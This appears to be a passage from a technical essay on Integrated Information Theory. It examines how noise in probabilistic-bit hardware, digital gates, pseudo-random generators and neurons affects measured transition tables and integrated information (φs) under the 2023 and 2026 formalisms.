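The junctions in this machine affect one another only through a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a reconfigurable digital chip that reads their states, computes the inputs and sends the next pulses. One junction can serve many p-bits in turn, so a problem with 444 p-bits ran on 250 junctions. If an analyst takes the junctions alone as the candidate system and holds the FPGA at its current state, as IIT requires for outside units, no junction influences any other over one update. The φs of the whole set is then zero, although the p-bit network in the equations may be densely connected.

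### A measured transition table with correlated outcomes

Chen, Sidi El Valli and colleagues (2026), in *Switching Characteristics of Electrically Connected Stochastically Actuated Magnetic Tunnel Junction Nanopillars*, wired two junctions in parallel so that they influence each other physically. Their procedure is close to the one that defines a TPM. A strong pulse sets both junctions to 0 or both to 1, a weaker pulse lets them switch, and a third pulse reads the result. They repeated this 100,000 times for each pulse voltage.

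At one voltage, a pair of junctions in state 00 stayed there with probability 0.44 and went to 11 with probability 0.51. The two tend to switch together because when one switches to high resistance, the voltage across the other increases. With a pulse of opposite sign, a pair in state 11 went to 01 with probability 0.56 and to 10 with probability 0.39, because the first junction to switch makes the other less likely to switch.

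These probabilities violate IIT's rule that units are independent given the previous state. From 00, the mixed outcomes 01 and 10 have a total probability of only 0.05. Multiplying the two junctions' separate probabilities would instead give each of the four outcomes between 0.21 and 0.29. The correlation arises within the 200-microsecond pulse. Chen and colleagues model it by dividing the pulse into short steps in which each junction switches independently, at a rate that depends on the present voltage. The pair fits IIT's formalism at these shorter steps but not over a whole pulse.

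Chen and colleagues could not set the pair directly to 01 or 10. To fill in those two rows, they used a pulse that often produces these states and kept only the trials in which it did. This gives the same result as an intervention only if whatever put the pair in 01 or 10 does not also affect the outcome of the next pulse. They expect the junctions to relax between pulses, which would satisfy this condition.

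### Transistors as a source of noise

Ordinary transistors can also supply the noise. Freitas, Massarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Taming non-equilibrium thermal fluctuations in subthreshold CMOS circuits*, ran pairs of inverters at supply voltages of about 0.14 volts, far below those of a processor. A passive circuit with the smallest capacitance they consider practical has thermal noise of about 4 millivolts. Running an inverter at around 0.16 volts multiplies the variance by about ten, which brings the noise to roughly 12 millivolts. An inverter in a processor suppresses the same kind of noise because it has a larger voltage range. Whether transistors form an almost deterministic gate or a random device can thus depend on how an engineer operates them.

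The company behind this work, Extropic, plans to use such circuits in large numbers. In *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models*, Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues (2025) measured a transistor-based random source. It has an S-shaped response, and its output loses its correlation with earlier output over about 100 nanoseconds. They simulated the complete machine but did not build it. Most of their simulations used grids of 4,900 units with 12 neighbours each. In *From One to One Billion* (2026), Extropic announced a chip called Z1 that has 269,568 p-bits with 16 neighbours each and a sampling rate above 50 megahertz. The company says the design has gone to the manufacturer and early access will begin in 2027.

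Aadit, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built the largest machine in this section, described in *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits*. It spreads a million p-bits over 18 FPGAs, which are digital chips, and makes 10¹² updates a second. In their main problem, each p-bit has up to six neighbours, with couplings of +1 or −1. For a p-bit with six neighbours, the 64 possible patterns produce only seven different inputs, so many patterns give the p-bit the same input before its noise has any effect.

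These machines also change their noise as they run. Aadit and colleagues raise β from 0.5 to 5 while searching for a good solution. Suppose that four neighbours push a p-bit towards +1 and two push it towards −1. By the update rule, it becomes +1 with probability 0.88 at β = 0.5, while at β = 5 it becomes −1 with a probability of about two in a billion. When the neighbours are evenly split, the probability of each state is 1/2 at any β. A p-bit therefore has no single r, even within one run.

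Neighbouring p-bits normally take turns updating, so that each responds to the current states of the others. If A updates before B, B responds to A's new state, and their outcomes are correlated over a full round. As with the coupled junctions, an analyst has to treat each turn as a separate update to keep the units independent. During each turn, the waiting p-bits keep their states and add no noise.

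### Synapses and ion channels

A neuron receives signals from other neurons at synapses and fires a brief electrical pulse, a spike, if they excite it enough. Much of its noise arises before the signals reach it. In *An evaluation of causes for unreliability of synaptic transmission* (1994), Christina Allen and Charles Stevens stimulated one or a few connections at a time in slices of the hippocampus. More than half of the arriving spikes produced no response. After testing for failures in the stimulation and along the nerve fibre, and for effects of low temperature, they concluded that the synapse itself releases its chemical transmitter only some of the time.

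Many unreliable synapses can together drive a neuron reliably. Suppose that 100 synapses receive a spike at the same time and each releases transmitter with probability 0.3, independently of the others. On average 30 synapses release transmitter, with a standard deviation of 4.6. A neuron that needs at least 20 releases to fire will fire with probability 0.99, but one that needs at least 30 will fire with probability 0.54. Like a logistic unit, the neuron is most random when its input is close to the threshold.

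Ion channels, the pores that carry current through the membrane, add noise because each one opens and closes at random. If 10,000 channels are each open with probability 0.1, the number of open channels varies by about 3% of its mean. With 100 channels, it varies by about 30%. Small structures have fewer channels, so they are noisier. Faisal, White and Laughlin (2005), in *Ion-Channel Noise Places Limits on the Miniaturization of the Brain's Wiring*, simulated thin nerve fibres and found that below a diameter of about 0.1 micrometres, random channel openings trigger so many false spikes that the fibre is of little use for communication.

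### Reliable spikes and variable responses

The mechanism that turns current into spikes can be much more precise. Mainen and Sejnowski (1995), in *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*, repeatedly injected the same current into neurons in slices of rat cortex. When the current was constant, the first spikes came at similar times in every trial, but later ones drifted apart. When the current fluctuated as synaptic input does, the neurons repeated their spike times to within a millisecond. Fast rises in the current push the neuron through its threshold quickly, which leaves little time for noise to shift the spike.

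The experiment supports the view of Albantakis and colleagues that neurons interact almost deterministically, but only for the production of spikes. An interaction between two neurons also includes the synapse, which Mainen and Sejnowski bypassed by injecting current directly into the cell. If a neuron's inputs are the spikes of other neurons, its r should therefore include the failures that Allen and Stevens measured.

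In a living brain, responses look far more random. If an experimenter shows an animal the same picture many times, the variance of a cortical neuron's spike count is about equal to its mean or somewhat larger, as Shadlen and Newsome (1998) describe in *The Variable Discharge of Cortical Neurons*. A neuron that averages ten spikes therefore has a standard deviation of at least about three. However, the neuron's other inputs can differ each time the picture is shown. In *Dynamics of Ongoing Activity*, Arieli, Sterkin and colleagues (1996) recorded activity across the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats, and could predict much of the difference between single responses from the activity already present when the stimulus arrived.

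Each row of a TPM fixes the states of all the neuron's inputs, so variation in those inputs does not count as noise in the neuron. The spread in the neuron's responses across repeated pictures therefore overstates the randomness that belongs in the TPM.

Lengthening the time step can also raise or lower r. Suppose the inputs are fixed and a neuron's spike time varies with a standard deviation of 1 ms around the middle of a time step. The spike falls within that step with probability 0.38 if the step is 1 ms long, and 0.99 if it is 5 ms long. The longer step is more reliable because it merges spike times that the shorter one would keep apart. Suppose instead that the inputs are unknown and the neuron fires at random, five times a second on average. It stays silent for 1 ms with probability 0.995 and for 100 ms with probability 0.61. A published figure for neuronal reliability can go into a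 TPM only if it comes with the time step and a list of what the experimenter held constant.

### Why single neurons are too noisy for a large complex

Even when r is high, a very large system of single neurons specifies almost no information, because selectivity multiplies the units' probabilities. If each of a million neurons goes to its selected state with probability 0.99, the product is about 10⁻⁴³⁶⁵. Informativeness is at most one bit per binary unit, so the whole system specifies less than 10⁻⁴³⁵⁸ ibits. This limit applies in both formalisms and to any wiring, and also to a million p-bits if they all update at once.

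Under the 2026 formalism's formula for separate copy units, the intrinsic information of a set of a million units peaks when each unit errs about once in 100,000 updates. Noise of 1% in single neurons would therefore count against a large complex, even though this version requires some noise. A large complex in the brain would need macro units, such as groups of neurons, that are more reliable than their members.

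Mayner and colleagues connect differentiation with the idea that the brain operates near the edge of chaos, where activity neither freezes nor becomes unstructured randomness. They do not give a value of r for neurons. The comparison is weakened because a network of deterministic units can also operate at the edge of chaos, yet its micro units have no differentiation in the 2026 formalism.

Varied activity also doesn't show that a system merges few of its states, because noise alone can make more states reachable. Marshall, Gomez-Ramirez and Tononi (2016), in *Integrated Information and State Differentiation*, used IIT 3.0 to study whether the number of states a system can reach, and the differences between them, could serve as a proxy for Φ, which nobody can calculate for a real brain. They found a positive relationship in small artificial networks. The AND pair, however, can reach two states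 without errors and all four with r = 0.9, while its EI falls from 0.81 bits to 0.60.

### Gate, p-bit and neuron compared

| | Digital gate | p-bit | Neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of randomness | Heat, particle strikes, badly timed signals | Heat in a magnet or transistor; in some machines a deterministic generator | Failed transmitter release, random opening of ion channels |
| Typical r | Above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵ per clock cycle | From 0.5 to almost 1, depending on β and the input | From about 0.4 to above 0.99 in the examples given here |
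| Degeneracy | High for AND and resets, none for reversible gates | Input patterns with the same weighted sum merge | Many input patterns lead to the same spike or to silence |
| More noise, 2023 formalism | Tends to lower φs, but by a negligible amount at real error rates | Tends to lower φs | Tends to lower φs |
| More noise, 2026 formalism | Can raise φs from almost zero in an integrated circuit | Raises φs of a small integrated set up to an optimum, then lowers it | Can raise it in small sets, lowers it in large sets of single neurons |

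The last two rows assume that the wiring and the grain stay the same. The degeneracy row describes single units, and a whole network may keep information that each unit loses.

### Software that only looks random

The million-p-bit machine takes most of its random numbers from linear-feedback shift registers. Such a register is a row of stored bits that all move one place along at every tick, and the exclusive OR of certain bits fills the empty place. The sequence looks random, but the same starting state always produces the same sequence. In the p-bit machine of *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026), each of 100,000 p-bits has its own 32-bit register running at 150 megahertz. A register of this length has at most 4,294,967,295 states to pass through before it repeats, so at that speed it repeats within about 29 seconds.

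If the register has this maximum period, no two states lead to the same next state. Its determinism and specificity are both 1, and its EI is 32 bits. Every bit eventually influences every other, so every cut removes some influence, and φs is positive in the 2023 formalism. In the 2026 formalism, φs is zero at the micro grain, apart from the tiny contribution of hardware errors.

An experimenter could easily draw up the wrong table for a p-bit that gets its random numbers this way. If she repeatedly set the p-bits to the same state while the registers kept running, she would see the S-shaped curve and write down probabilities such as 0.88. But the registers are units too, and 0.88 is wrong whether or not the system includes them. If it includes them, each row of the table has a single entry of 1. If it leaves them out, they are held at their current states, which also makes the p-bit's next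 state certain.

Aadit and colleagues compared their machine with a graphics processor that used a different pseudo-random generator, and solution quality improved at nearly the same rate on both. For one sampling experiment they replaced the shift registers, because correlations between the registers' outputs can bias the results. A better pseudo-random generator can therefore make the results more reliable, but it would not add differentiation at the micro grain. A physical source of randomness could, and it may also be smaller. According to *Metrics for spin-based computing* (2025), a projected magnetic p-bit would need about ten thousand times fewer transistors than a high-quality pseudo-random generator.

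### A random source on one part of a chip

Many processors contain a physical random number generator, but a generator that only sends signals adds nothing to any system at the micro grain. Suppose the generator is a unit R that becomes 0 or 1 with equal probability at every tick and sends its state to the rest of the chip. Nothing in the chip affects R. If the candidate system includes R, cutting the connections from the rest of the system to R changes nothing, so φs is zero. If the candidate leaves R out, R is an outside source of noise, which does not add the differentiation the chip lacks.

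A p-bit can add something because its input sets its probabilities. Take a swap pair in which A copies B without error and B copies A with reliability r. The weakest cut removes the connection from A to B, and

φs = min{r log₂(2r), −log₂ r}

This is the formula for a single noisy copy unit, so the maximum is the same. One noisy unit is enough to give the pair a positive φs in the 2026 formalism, provided it is part of the loop.

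In a larger chip, the wiring limits this benefit. If this pair sits beside a memory whose current contents do not affect the pair, a cut between them still changes nothing, and the φs of the pair and memory together is zero. The 117-gate computer of Findlay and colleagues would also have zero φs if one of its gates were replaced with a p-bit, because of its ignored program bits.

### Chance and ignorance

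Two devices can have the same measured table even though only one of them involves chance. Suppose one copy unit switches with probability 1/8 because of a quantum event with no prior cause. Another switches whenever three particular bits of a long shift register are all 1, which happens in almost exactly one update out of eight. Someone who cannot see the register would record r = 0.875 for both.

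| Device | φs, 2023 (ibits) | φs, 2026 (ibits) |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum copy unit | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| Copy unit with a hidden register, from the measured table | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| The same copy unit, with the register held at its current state | 1 | 0 |

IIT's rules require the last row for the second device, because the register is a real set of units outside the copy unit. So the theory must treat the two devices differently at the micro grain, but the measured table doesn't show the difference between them.

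Real noise sources are harder to sort. *Self-correcting High-speed Opto-electronic Probabilistic Computer* (2025) describes a p-bit with a quantum photonic source, which comes close to the first device if quantum events really are random. In the transistor circuits of Freitas and colleagues, thermal fluctuations supply about 70% of the signal power over the measured range. The team attributes most of the rest to slow changes in conductivity, which physicists usually trace to defects that trap and release charge. A trap is either full or empty, so someone could in principle count it as a unit. Part of the apparent noise would then be the effect of a known state. The thermal part might shrink in the same way if someone could track every electron.

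Mayner and colleagues point to accounts that treat quantum indeterminism as a basic feature of physical reality. The quantum copy unit keeps its φs only if such an account is right. Bohmian mechanics is a deterministic interpretation that reproduces the standard quantum statistics with particles that follow definite paths. If it is true, the quantum copy unit also has hidden variables, and its φs is zero when calculated from a complete table. Experiments that only confirm the standard statistics cannot distinguish Bohmian mechanics from an indeterministic account.

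At a macro grain, Mayner and colleagues count uncertainty about the micro state as a source of alternatives. The analysis could then treat the two devices alike, but only if the hidden variables lie inside the macro unit, because it starts everything outside the unit from its current state. The shift register would therefore supply alternatives only if it counted as part of the unit, even though the circuit and its behaviour would be the same either way. But if the integration test for macro units uses the 2026 φs, a copy unit and an error-free register fail it, and the second device has no φs wherever one draws the boundary.
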